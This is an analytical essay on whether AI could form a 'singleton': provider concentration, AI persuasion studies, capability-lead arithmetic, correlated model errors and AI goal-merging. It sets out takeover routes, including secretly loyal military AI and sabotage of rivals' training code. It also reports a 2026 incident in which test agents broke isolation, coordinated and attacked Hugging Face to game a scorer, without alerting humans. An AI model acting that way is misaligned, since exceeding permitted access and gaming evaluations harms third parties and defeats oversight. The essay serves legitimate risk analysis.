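Overall, Eric Drexler was right that AI could become very general without one machine improving itself in secret, and that much of the work would consist of limited tasks. He underestimated how much people would want agents and how easily developers could turn a general model into one. A comprehensive set of services could remain a set of tools, but only if people deliberately kept it that way and accepted the delays.

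### An agent is not yet a singleton

Even if the hospital handed everything over to its planner, and the planner turned out to be highly capable and badly behaved, it would still be far from a singleton. It would lack the first of Bostrom's two powers because it couldn't stop the hospital from switching it off, and the second because it would have no control over taxes or territory.

Greater intelligence would not be enough to change this. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligent machine might have "superpowers", such as hacking or persuading people. Drexler pointed out that by Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined. A modern fighter jet could have destroyed any air force of 1916, but today it would face other modern jets. Similarly, a superintelligent planner would have no superpowers if the hospital's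 rivals, its regulators and the police all had AI about as good.

That depends on the others keeping up. One country might develop much better computer chips and keep them secret, or one company's research tools might improve so quickly that nobody else could catch up. Drexler answered that the world should prepare by using advanced AI for defence before any dangerous agent appeared, and by giving the defenders far more resources than an attacker could get. Without this preparation, an agent with a large enough lead might overpower everyone else.

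Without such a lead, an agent would have to get its power some other way. A planner in one hospital has very little power. A planner that ran every hospital, bank and ministry through the same provider would have much more, and so would thousands of separate planners working together.

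## Could the provider of a service used by everyone come to control everyone?

If every hospital, bank and ministry ran on the same provider's AI, that provider could disrupt all of them and might be able to steer them. It would still be a long way from ruling them. The route from selling a popular service to becoming a singleton has roughly six steps:

1. Large providers can offer better or cheaper AI than small ones.
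2. Most people and organisations therefore use one provider.
3. They come to depend on it and can't easily leave.
4. The provider influences their decisions.
5. It turns this influence into political or military power.
6. It stops anyone from catching up with it or replacing it.

The early steps have partly happened, although with a handful of providers instead of one. The last two steps are much harder because governments have armies and courts and AI companies don't. A provider would probably need either a government on its side or a lead over its rivals that kept growing.

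### Does the biggest provider win?

Training an AI model costs the same however many people use it. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a provider with a million customers has to recover $1,000 from each, while one with a billion customers needs only $1. Running the model for each customer costs extra, so the real advantage is smaller, but a big provider can still spend more on its next model. It also sees more of what people ask for and where its AI fails.

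In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that training a leading model cost about $100 million and that he expected the cost to reach $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Very few companies could pay that much.

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that size gives no lasting advantage. A foundation model is a large general model on which other companies build products. Developers train these models mostly on text from the public internet, using published methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on training. That figure excludes hardware, salaries and earlier experiments, so it understates what a newcomer would need to spend, but it is still far below Amodei's forecast.

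Grogan uses "singleton" to mean one large, closed model as the end point of AI development, and he thinks the technical case for it has failed. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly predicts a society of many AIs and people instead of one giant mind. Neither prediction rules out a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because one company could own most of that society, just as one company can own many factories.

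Customers have also kept paying for the leading closed models. Grogan, writing in March 2026, put Anthropic's revenue at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025. In its latest quarter, Anthropic took in $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year. Revenue can rise while prices fall if people use much more of a service, but free alternatives don't seem to have undercut this business.

No company has a clear lead over the others, though. OpenAI's ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but Anthropic earns more than OpenAI. In early September, *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points each. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, according to Artificial Analysis's page on the model. Which model leads also depends on the test.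 When Astra came out, the research institute Epoch AI gave it the highest score yet on a different index.

The claim that open-weight models have reached the frontier now looks too strong. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) covers September's strongest open-weight model, which Xiaomi says scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index. That is about 12 points below the leader.

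Customers may find it hardest to leave the cloud companies, which rent out the computers that AI runs on. Grogan points out that moving enormous amounts of data between clouds is slow and expensive, that businesses build their networks and security around one cloud, and that approval to handle government secrets takes years to get. Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which also has money from Google. Someone who switched AI services might therefore still depend on the same data centres.

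### Dependence on AI and dependence on a provider

An accounting firm that uses AI for everything would be in trouble if all AI disappeared. But if the firm could switch to another provider within a few days, its current provider would have little power over it.

Switching providers gets harder as an AI collects information about its user. An assistant that has handled a family's money, illnesses and arguments for five years has details that a competitor would have to gather from scratch. An organisation may also no longer employ anyone who can do the work during the switch.

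*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose control in this sense without an AI gaining it. If a hospital's staff forget how to schedule operations and the scheduling AI breaks down, the hospital loses control of its operating theatres, but nobody else gains it. Dependence on a service gives its provider power only if the provider can choose when to withdraw or change the service.

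It's not clear how hard switching is today. Grogan claims that a customer can replace one company's model with another's in an afternoon, but also that a change in a provider's policies disrupts every defence contractor that has built systems on its models. Both claims may be true, since a programmer can switch quickly while a contractor may have to retest a military system and get it approved again.

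Hospitals test their backup generators, and they could test a backup AI by running on it for a day every month. The tests would cost money, so a hospital that skipped them would look more efficient until it needed to switch to the backup.

People can also depend on a provider without being influenced by it. Most people can't do without electricity, but that doesn't let the power company influence how they vote. An AI provider could have more influence because its product gives people advice about what to do.

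### How well can AI change people's minds?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. In the first experiment, the typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

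The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters also earned more per conversation if they did well compared with the AI.

| Persuader | Experience and preparation | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
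| Winners of a persuasion tournament | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | A prompt telling it to persuade with information | About 13 |

No individual human did reliably better than the AI. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

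The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Those claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were barely more likely to feel that it had lied. A provider could therefore mislead its users without losing much of their trust, unless somebody else checked its claims.

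The last experiment used real money. People received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People given a new chance to donate about four and a half months after the charity conversations showed no lasting effect from either the AI or the humans.

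One conversation with an AI therefore won't give a provider lasting control of anybody's opinions. But a provider that everyone used could talk to the same people every day, and it would know far more about them than about a stranger in an experiment. Repetition might keep the effect from fading, or people might get used to the AI's arguments and discount them. We can't tell which from the experiments, because each follow-up measured the effect of a single conversation months earlier.

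Hackenburg and colleagues also explain why giving both sides the same AI might not keep a contest fair. For example, in a referendum on whether to break up the largest AI provider, both campaigns could pay for the provider's best model, but the provider could make that model slightly worse at arguing for the break-up. The campaigns would have equal access, but the provider would still have an advantage over both. This is a strong reason to doubt that access alone will prevent oligarchy.

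Outsiders could look for this kind of bias by asking the model to argue each side thousands of times and comparing the results. The bias would be harder to detect if the model changed its behaviour only for certain voters. Competing AIs would help, since a campaign that distrusted one could use another. It would also help if people got some of their news from human beings.

### From influence to force

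A provider that won a referendum would still not rule the country, because the government could take over the provider's data centres the next day if the army and police obeyed orders. To become a singleton, the provider would have to control those forces or make them unable to stop it.

If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, anyone planning a coup would need the obedience of the AI systems instead of people. A head of state could order the army to install systems that obeyed only him. The provider could also train the systems to be secretly loyal to its own leaders, so that they served the army well in every test but obeyed those leaders once the coup began. If those systems then helped to design their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

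The provider's leaders could also keep the best AI for themselves. They might have the equivalent of a million planners, hackers and weapons designers while the government used last year's model. This possibility is why a government should care who trains the AI in its army, as well as who gives it orders, though it is not evidence that any provider has planned a coup.

So far, governments have been able to overpower providers. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI, and the secretary of war designated the company a supply chain risk, under laws that the government had used against Huawei and Kaspersky. Anthropic challenged the designation in court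 on 9 March.

Grogan sides with the government, arguing that a private company has no authority to decide which lawful uses a state may make of a strategic technology. This argument is strong while the government is democratic and obeys the law. But if a president were planning to stay in power illegally, a provider's refusal could be one of the last obstacles, much as an officer's refusal has been in the past. The government was drafting procurement rules that would remove that obstacle by making suppliers grant irrevocable rights of use.

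The provider and the government can therefore restrain each other, and the danger is greatest if they combine. A government could reduce that danger by buying military AI from several providers, letting rival teams of experts inspect each system, and keeping people in enough key jobs to stop an illegal order. It could also require military AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, even the person at the top of the chain of command. All these measures are easier to arrange before the army depends on AI.

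### Would the leaders be in charge, or their AI?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats a takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. In a human takeover the AI does what the provider's leaders want, whereas in an AI takeover it has its own goals and has to deceive or overpower people, including those leaders.

For some time, it might be hard to tell whether the provider or its AI was in control. A chief executive could announce every decision while the AI chose all the options she considered and wrote all the reports she read. Whether she was in control would depend on whether she could switch the AI off or change its goals, and perhaps nobody, including her, would know that until she tried.

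A human attempt to take power would also make an AI takeover easier. Its leaders would have to give their AI weapons and access to government systems, and remove the people most likely to stop it. Handing over power as promised would be good evidence that the AI was obedient, but if it kept power instead, nobody would be left to help the leaders stop it.

People might also lose power without anyone planning to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to take part. If AI does the work, makes the entertainment and advises the ministers, voting and consumer choice may lose much of their effect.

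For example, a supermarket chain might let AI choose its stock because the AI wastes less food. Its suppliers might let AI negotiate their contracts, and its investors might let AI decide which chains to fund. A manager who insisted on making decisions herself would lose money, so the investors would replace her. Each of these choices is sensible, but after enough of them the chain might stop selling a product that customers like but that is awkward for its machines to handle, and it would be nobody's job to object.

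Kulveit and colleagues think losses like this would reinforce each other, because economic power both shapes culture and politics and is shaped by them. The provider's own leaders could lose power in the same way. If every competitor followed its AI's advice immediately, a chief executive who took time to consider that advice might lose her job.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume AI will improve without interruption and neglect how society shapes technology. The supermarket's staff could strike, its customers could leave, and parliament could require a human manager. These are real obstacles, though some get weaker as companies need fewer people.

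Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat some AI systems as already a centre of power, alongside people, states and businesses. They note that such systems screen job applicants and decide on loans. They claim that AI now affects society as an institution does, not that it is conscious or a person. But a bank can still replace an AI if it dislikes the AI's decisions, so most of this power seems to belong to the bank for now.

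Gradual disempowerment also does not have to produce a singleton. If thousands of AI-run companies competed with each other, perhaps neither people nor any single AI would control the result. A singleton would emerge only if something could direct all the companies, such as a provider whose models they all ran on.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Suppose a leading provider and its rival both double the capability of their AI every T months, and the rival is L months behind. The rival is now where the leader was L months ago, and since then the leader has doubled its capability L/T times. The leader is therefore ahead by a factor of

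2^(L/T)

If the rival is four months behind, the leader is twice as capable when capability doubles every four months and sixteen times as capable when it doubles every month.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lag | Leader's advantage with a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 4,096 times |

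*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that effective training compute was growing more than tenfold a year. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how well developers use it. At exactly tenfold a year, it doubles about every 3.6 months, so a provider with a four-month lead would have a little over twice its rival's effective compute. That advantage might attract many customers, but it wouldn't be enough to win a war.

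If both companies grow at the same steady rate, a leader that is twice as capable as its rival today will still be twice as capable in five years, however much both have improved. The leader can pull away only if it grows faster.

Recursive self-improvement could widen a leader's advantage if each improvement made the next one easier. Suppose the first doubling in capability takes four months, the second three, the third two, and the fourth one. After ten months, the leader is 16 times as capable as when it began. A rival that started four months later has had six months to improve and is about 3.2 times as capable as when it began. The leader was twice as capable as the rival when the rival started and is now about five times as capable, although the rival is still four months behind.

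If each improvement makes the next one harder, the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose the leader's capability doubles in four months, again in the next five, and again in the next six. After those fifteen months, the leader is only about 1.6 times as capable as its rival.

Nobody knows which pattern AI research will follow once AI does most of it. So far, developers have had to keep multiplying their computing power to get steady improvements, which suggests diminishing returns. They also need chips, electricity and buildings, and better ideas alone don't get them these much sooner. But AI that could learn new skills without a whole new training run might improve much faster than current models.

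The length of each round of improvement matters too. If training a new model takes four months, a company four months ahead completes about one round before its rival reaches the point where the company started. If a round takes a day, the same company completes about 120. Each round would also need to bring a large gain, since 120 tiny improvements might not add up to much.

Even a large lead in capability may take time to turn into power. A provider with such a lead would still have to persuade voters, build factories or break into other people's computers, and its rivals would be improving in the meantime. Hacking could be quick, but winning elections or buying up an industry would take years, and a lead of a few months might be gone by then.

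The leader also has to beat all its rivals together. If power adds up, two equal rivals can match a leader twice as capable as either, but it would take sixteen to match one sixteen times as capable. Napoleon could usually defeat any one of his enemies, but he lost when enough of them fought him at once. AI companies and governments would have the same reason to join forces, if they noticed the danger in time and trusted each other more than they feared the leader.

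### Keeping rivals down

A provider could grow faster than everybody else, or it could slow them down. It could buy most of the new chips, take over promising start-ups, or lobby for safety rules that only a large company could afford to follow. OpenAI's terms already forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models. Companies in other industries use similar methods to protect their business, and these methods leave rivals time to complain to regulators or find other suppliers.

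Sabotage would be faster. A very capable AI might break into a rival's computers and delete its models. It might do better to add small errors to the rival's training code, so that the next model performed poorly for no obvious reason. Rivals could defend themselves by keeping copies offline, checking their code with AI from another source, and disconnecting their most important computers from the internet. If defence is easier than attack, their AI wouldn't have to be as good as the attacker's, but nobody can be sure that defence will be easier.

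Sabotaging another company could also start a conflict with that company's government. A provider based in America would have to stop Chinese developers as well as American ones, and China has nuclear weapons. A company that had overcome every rival at home would not be a singleton if another country could still threaten it. To become one, it would need the power to disarm that country or an agreement that the country could never leave.

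### Remedies against a provider's power

Competition law lets regulators act on the market itself by blocking mergers, forbidding exclusive contracts and breaking up companies, but the process is slow. The American government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974 and didn't complete its break-up until 1984. An AI provider might become a very different company in a year.

In one respect, an AI provider would be easier to break up than a telephone company, because a court could give two companies copies of the same model but couldn't give both the same telephone line to each house. The two companies could compete from the first day with equally good AI, although both would inherit any flaw or hidden loyalty in it. They would also need separate computing power, or the one that kept the data centres would soon be ahead again.

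Other remedies make it easier for people to leave. European law already gives people a right to transfer the data they have given one company to another. But much of an AI assistant's value is in what it has inferred about its user. A new assistant may not be able to work out from a list of old conversations that its user always regrets agreeing to meetings on Fridays.

User-held memory would go further. The assistant would write what it learned into a file on the user's own device, in a format that any provider's AI could read. The user could then change providers quickly, or give each provider only the part of the file it needed. Providers might copy the file as they read it, so the law would have to forbid this. Some would no doubt try to make their own assistants work badly with the file. User-held memory also would not stop a provider from slanting its advice to the people who stayed.

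Open-weight models give people an alternative to a provider's service. No provider can take back a model that people have already downloaded, so it can't threaten to leave them without a model. Grogan argues that governments should value open weights for the same reason, because a government that holds a model's weights doesn't depend on the seller's policies or finances.

This protection depends on how good the latest open model is. If open-model developers stopped publishing, or fell several years behind, people could still leave the leading provider but would lose a lot by doing so. Users also need computers to run these models, so many would still depend on the cloud companies. Some models may also be too dangerous to publish.

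A public provider could offer AI to everyone, as a library offers books, without trying to profit from keeping its users. This would break a private monopoly but might create a public one, run by a government that already controls the army and collects taxes. An independent body could run the service, as happens with public broadcasters in some countries, and several countries could share it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and the most important parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, so that no single government or company could seize everything. It also recommends that many parties, within and across countries, keep their access to the best AI.

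None of these remedies limits how the provider's leaders use their own AI. The leaders could let everyone leave freely and still use an unreleased model to plan a coup. The law could therefore limit the provider's own use of its models. For example, it could require the leaders to use models with the same safeguards as their customers, and to get the agreement of several people, including some from outside the company, before removing those safeguards. The system would keep a record of every large internal project, and independent inspectors would test new models for hidden loyalties.

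Banks have long used a similar rule for their vaults, requiring two people to open them together. It works because the second person can tell what the first is doing. An inspector checking millions of AI conversations would need AI to read them, and if that AI came from the provider, the provider would control what the inspector found.

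## Could many copies, or many different AIs, act as one agent?

An inspector who doesn't trust a provider's AI to check its own work could use another company's AI instead. This helps only if the second AI doesn't make the same mistakes as the first or take its side. If it does either, a world with many AIs could be less divided than it looks.

AIs can resemble a single agent to three different degrees:

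1. Their outputs may be similar. AIs in two hospitals might overlook the same kind of tumour without either having any effect on the other.
2. They may share a goal. If both want fewer people anywhere to die of cancer, each has a reason to help the other, even if they have never exchanged a message.
3. They may coordinate, by agreeing on a plan, dividing up the work and keeping their promises.

AIs that produce similar outputs can do a lot of damage, but similarity alone can't make them a singleton, because nothing is choosing the overall result. AIs that share a goal or coordinate come closer, but together they would still need both of the powers in Bostrom's definition.

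### A thousand advisers

Suppose 1,000 towns each ask an AI adviser whether their water is safe to drink, and each adviser is wrong 1% of the time. If the advisers make their mistakes independently, about ten towns get a wrong answer, and the chance that all 1,000 do is practically zero. If the advisers are identical and see the same evidence, they all give the same answer, so there is a 1% chance that every town gets a wrong one.

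On average, ten answers are wrong in both cases. But if only ten towns are poisoned, the other 990 can send doctors and clean water, whereas nobody can help if every town is poisoned. After a hundred such questions, there is about a 63% chance that the identical advisers have all failed together at least once.

Real AIs fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose N advisers each estimate a number, such as the amount of lead in the water, and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always move together. If the advisers are equally accurate, averaging all their estimates is only as reliable as averaging the estimates of this many independent advisers:

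N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 10 advisers count as | 1,000 advisers count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes 1,000 advisers worth only 91. At 0.6, going from ten advisers to 1,000 makes almost no difference.

### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In a test of 71 models on 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, they chose the same one 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. In a test of 349 models on another 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was about 42%, compared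 with 13% by chance.

More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Competition may therefore not produce variety, since every company is trying to make its models more accurate. Part of the effect may be that good models get the easy questions right and miss only those with an especially plausible wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same ranking, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter.

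Models' errors are also highly correlated when they estimate numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates counted as about 1.65 independent ones.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model that bet against each other on future events were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, while one copy working alone was right 70.2%.

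*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures are less worrying than they sound, because forecasters' errors can match even when none of them has made a mistake. If three careful weather forecasters all say there is a 50% chance of rain and it rains, their errors are identical. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. To tell how much of the correlation is specific to AI, researchers would need to put the same questions to human experts who had read the same news.

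### Do models also have the same ideas?

Models could agree without sharing any mistakes, because many questions have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They used software to score how close the answers were in meaning, and answers from different models were on average between 71% and 82% similar. For example, when asked to describe some iPhone cases, models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

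Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are hard to interpret. Metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief express different ideas, but both are short sentences about time. They found that pairs of answers like these typically score about 70%, close to the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues reported. Some of the effect remained, since very similar pairs were still two to three times as common in the original results as among answers that expressed different ideas.

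Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither paper measured how varied human answers would be. The models may be less original than people, or they may have learned a common metaphor from human writing.

### What does agreement cost?

Sharing a good algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. The firms then choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

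"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" considers two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates, where each firm can use a shared ranking algorithm or make its own list. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, but the two firms together hire worse people than if neither had used it. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the candidate the algorithm ranked second. If that firm makes its own list, it reassesses the remaining candidates and may notice someone the algorithm underrated.

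The loss may not be very large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated an upper limit on the welfare loss in a related hiring market, and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk there. But a bad hire at one firm doesn't usually cause bad hires at others. Correlated mistakes would matter much more if the same models ran banks or defended computer networks, since an attacker who found a trick that worked on one could use it on all of them.

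None of this makes the models one agent. Two chess programs can misjudge a position in the same way while playing against each other.

### Could AIs come to share a goal?

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could arise if every sufficiently advanced culture came to accept the same values. Similarly, AIs with the same values could act as one agent without anyone giving orders. If every powerful AI wanted to protect all forests, anyone who tried to cut one down would face the same opposition everywhere, as if a single government had banned it.

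It is unclear, however, why AIs' values would converge. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom himself argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make AIs share values. They might share values if there are moral truths that they discover and care about, or if similar companies train them in similar ways.

AIs with different goals could still adopt a common code, which is Bostrom's other route to a singleton without a ruler. Suppose a deal between two followers of the code is worth 3 to each, a deal between two outsiders is worth 2 to each, and a deal between a follower and an outsider is worth 1 to each. If a fraction f of all AIs follow the code and everyone deals with everyone equally often, a follower averages 1 + 2f per deal and an outsider averages 2 − f. Followers do better than outsiders once more than a third of AIs follow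 the code. After that, each AI that joins gives the others more reason to join.

The code would also have to cover many kinds of behavior to produce a singleton. A rule against hacking other followers of the code might spread to every AI, but it would leave them free to compete in other ways.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) that advanced AIs will probably be very similar. Training a model costs far more than running it, so a company that has trained one will run many copies. Competitors will tend to copy whatever method worked, because inventing a new one is expensive and risky. Hubinger was mainly interested in whether AIs do what their makers intend, and he expected nearly all of them to be alike in this respect.

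If he is right, a safe first advanced AI would probably mean that most of those that follow are safe too. If the first only pretends to be safe, the others may be pretending as well, and they could find it easy to cooperate because they are so alike. People might not get a small disaster as a warning, since each AI could wait until all of them were ready to act.

His point about cost seems right, and companies do use similar training methods. But even identical copies don't necessarily have a common goal. If each copy's goal is to get computers for itself, the copies' goals conflict, whereas if each copy's goal is for the world to contain more forests, they all have the same goal. The studies of correlated errors don't show which of these describes current models, if either does, because they measured answers and not goals.

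### Could AIs bargain their way into one agent?

AIs with conflicting goals might still decide to become one agent, as the computer scientist Wei Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost, for example by merging* (2019). Cooperation is hard for companies and countries because they have to negotiate, watch each other and punish cheating. Dai suggested that AIs could avoid much of this work by combining their goals into one.

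Suppose two equally strong AIs want the same 100 data centres for different purposes, and a fight would destroy 40 of them. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so each would get 30 on average by fighting. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 30.

They could simply take 50 each, but then both would have to keep guarding against an attack. Alternatively, they could both change their goals, or build a new AI to replace them, so that whatever controls the data centres tries to maximise

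w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome serves each AI's original goal, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that the AIs agree on. A stronger AI could demand more weight for its own goal. After the merger, no separate parties would be left to break the agreement.

Dai concluded that AIs that can merge may have less reason to respect human property. Hanson had hoped that AIs would respect it because they would need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves, but AIs that can merge may not need those laws.

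The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that the AIs can make verifiable commitments, since an AI might promise to change its goals and secretly keep the old ones. Unlike a human leader, a program can at least show its code. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of many diverse AIs, mentions research by Andrew Critch and others on programs that read each other's code and cooperate when they can confirm that the other will too.

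The essay presents this as a way to keep power divided, because people's own AIs could make and keep agreements without a central authority. The same ability could help people cooperate as equals or help their AIs merge.

Verification would be very hard with current models. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably read its goals from them. It may not have a stable goal that could be written as a formula. An AI could also show one program and run another, or hide a copy of its earlier version on a computer the others don't know about. Copies of one model could predict each other more easily, but they might still have different instructions and memories.

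The second condition is that there is a division everyone prefers to conflict. In the example, if each AI believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each expects to get 54 data centres from a fight. Satisfying both would take 108, and there are only 100. The political scientist James Fearon explained some wars between states in a similar way. The AIs could compare evidence about their strength, but each would gain by exaggerating its own.

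More parties make agreement harder. Three equally strong AIs could split the data centres equally, but if two merge first, they might take everything. The third could then try to break up the alliance by offering one of its members a better deal. If commitments are binding, the AIs may race to be in the first alliance, which could produce a single agent that most of them never wanted to join.

### Agents that joined forces

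In July 2026, AI agents coordinated on a large scale without permission. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and recorded reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

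The test had accidentally given many of the agents tasks that could not be done in the permitted way. These agents looked for a way to make the test's automatic scorer pass them anyway, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scorer worked. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, and much of their effort was unnecessary.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to that one agent. Some agents took charge of particular jobs, and others could veto a plan or ask everyone to wait. Several agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might produce information for the rest.

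About 500 of the agents that communicated did not join the attack, but few seem to have stayed out because they objected. Many had probably stopped running before it began. Of the 533 agents active when the attack was growing fastest, more than 90% quickly took part. Wijk and colleagues described one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

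Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have more than one motive. The AI found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The investigators warned that they had not checked these results in detail.

So the agents had a common purpose, but it was narrow and came mostly from their situation. They were all taking the same test, and many had the same problem with it. About 95% were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances. We can't tell from the incident whether the agents would have cooperated if their users had been competitors, or whether they had any goal that would have outlasted the test.

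Words like "veto" and "volunteer" can also suggest human-like intentions that AIs may not have. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses terms such as "planning" and "colluding" to describe patterns of behaviour, without implying such intentions. But a coordinated attack does the same damage whether or not the AIs intend it.

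The agents did all this without the verifiable commitments that a merger would need. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to cryptographically sign their messages. A signature can prove who made a promise but not that the sender will keep it. One agent promised to take part in a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours, until another pressed it to go ahead. Others ignored requests to wait, and at least one complained that somebody had overwritten its work.

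The group was nowhere near a singleton. Most of its leading members stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining attackers the next day. But the incident weakens the argument that many separate AIs will act separately by default, because hundreds of these agents worked together on the attack within days, although nobody had designed them to do so.

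### Can differences between AIs keep them apart?

Copies of one model often work for people who disagree. Two copies might negotiate the sale of a house, one told to get the highest price and the other the lowest. As long as they follow those instructions, they have no more reason to help each other than two human estate agents would. This is how most people use AI today, and it's a good reason not to count every copy of a popular model as part of one agent.

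This protection depends on the copies following their instructions. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents ignored instructions to use only one method of attack on one target. Copies serving rival users could also share a hidden loyalty, perhaps to their provider. Someone could test for this by having copies negotiate against each other many times and checking whether they get worse results for their users than different models do.

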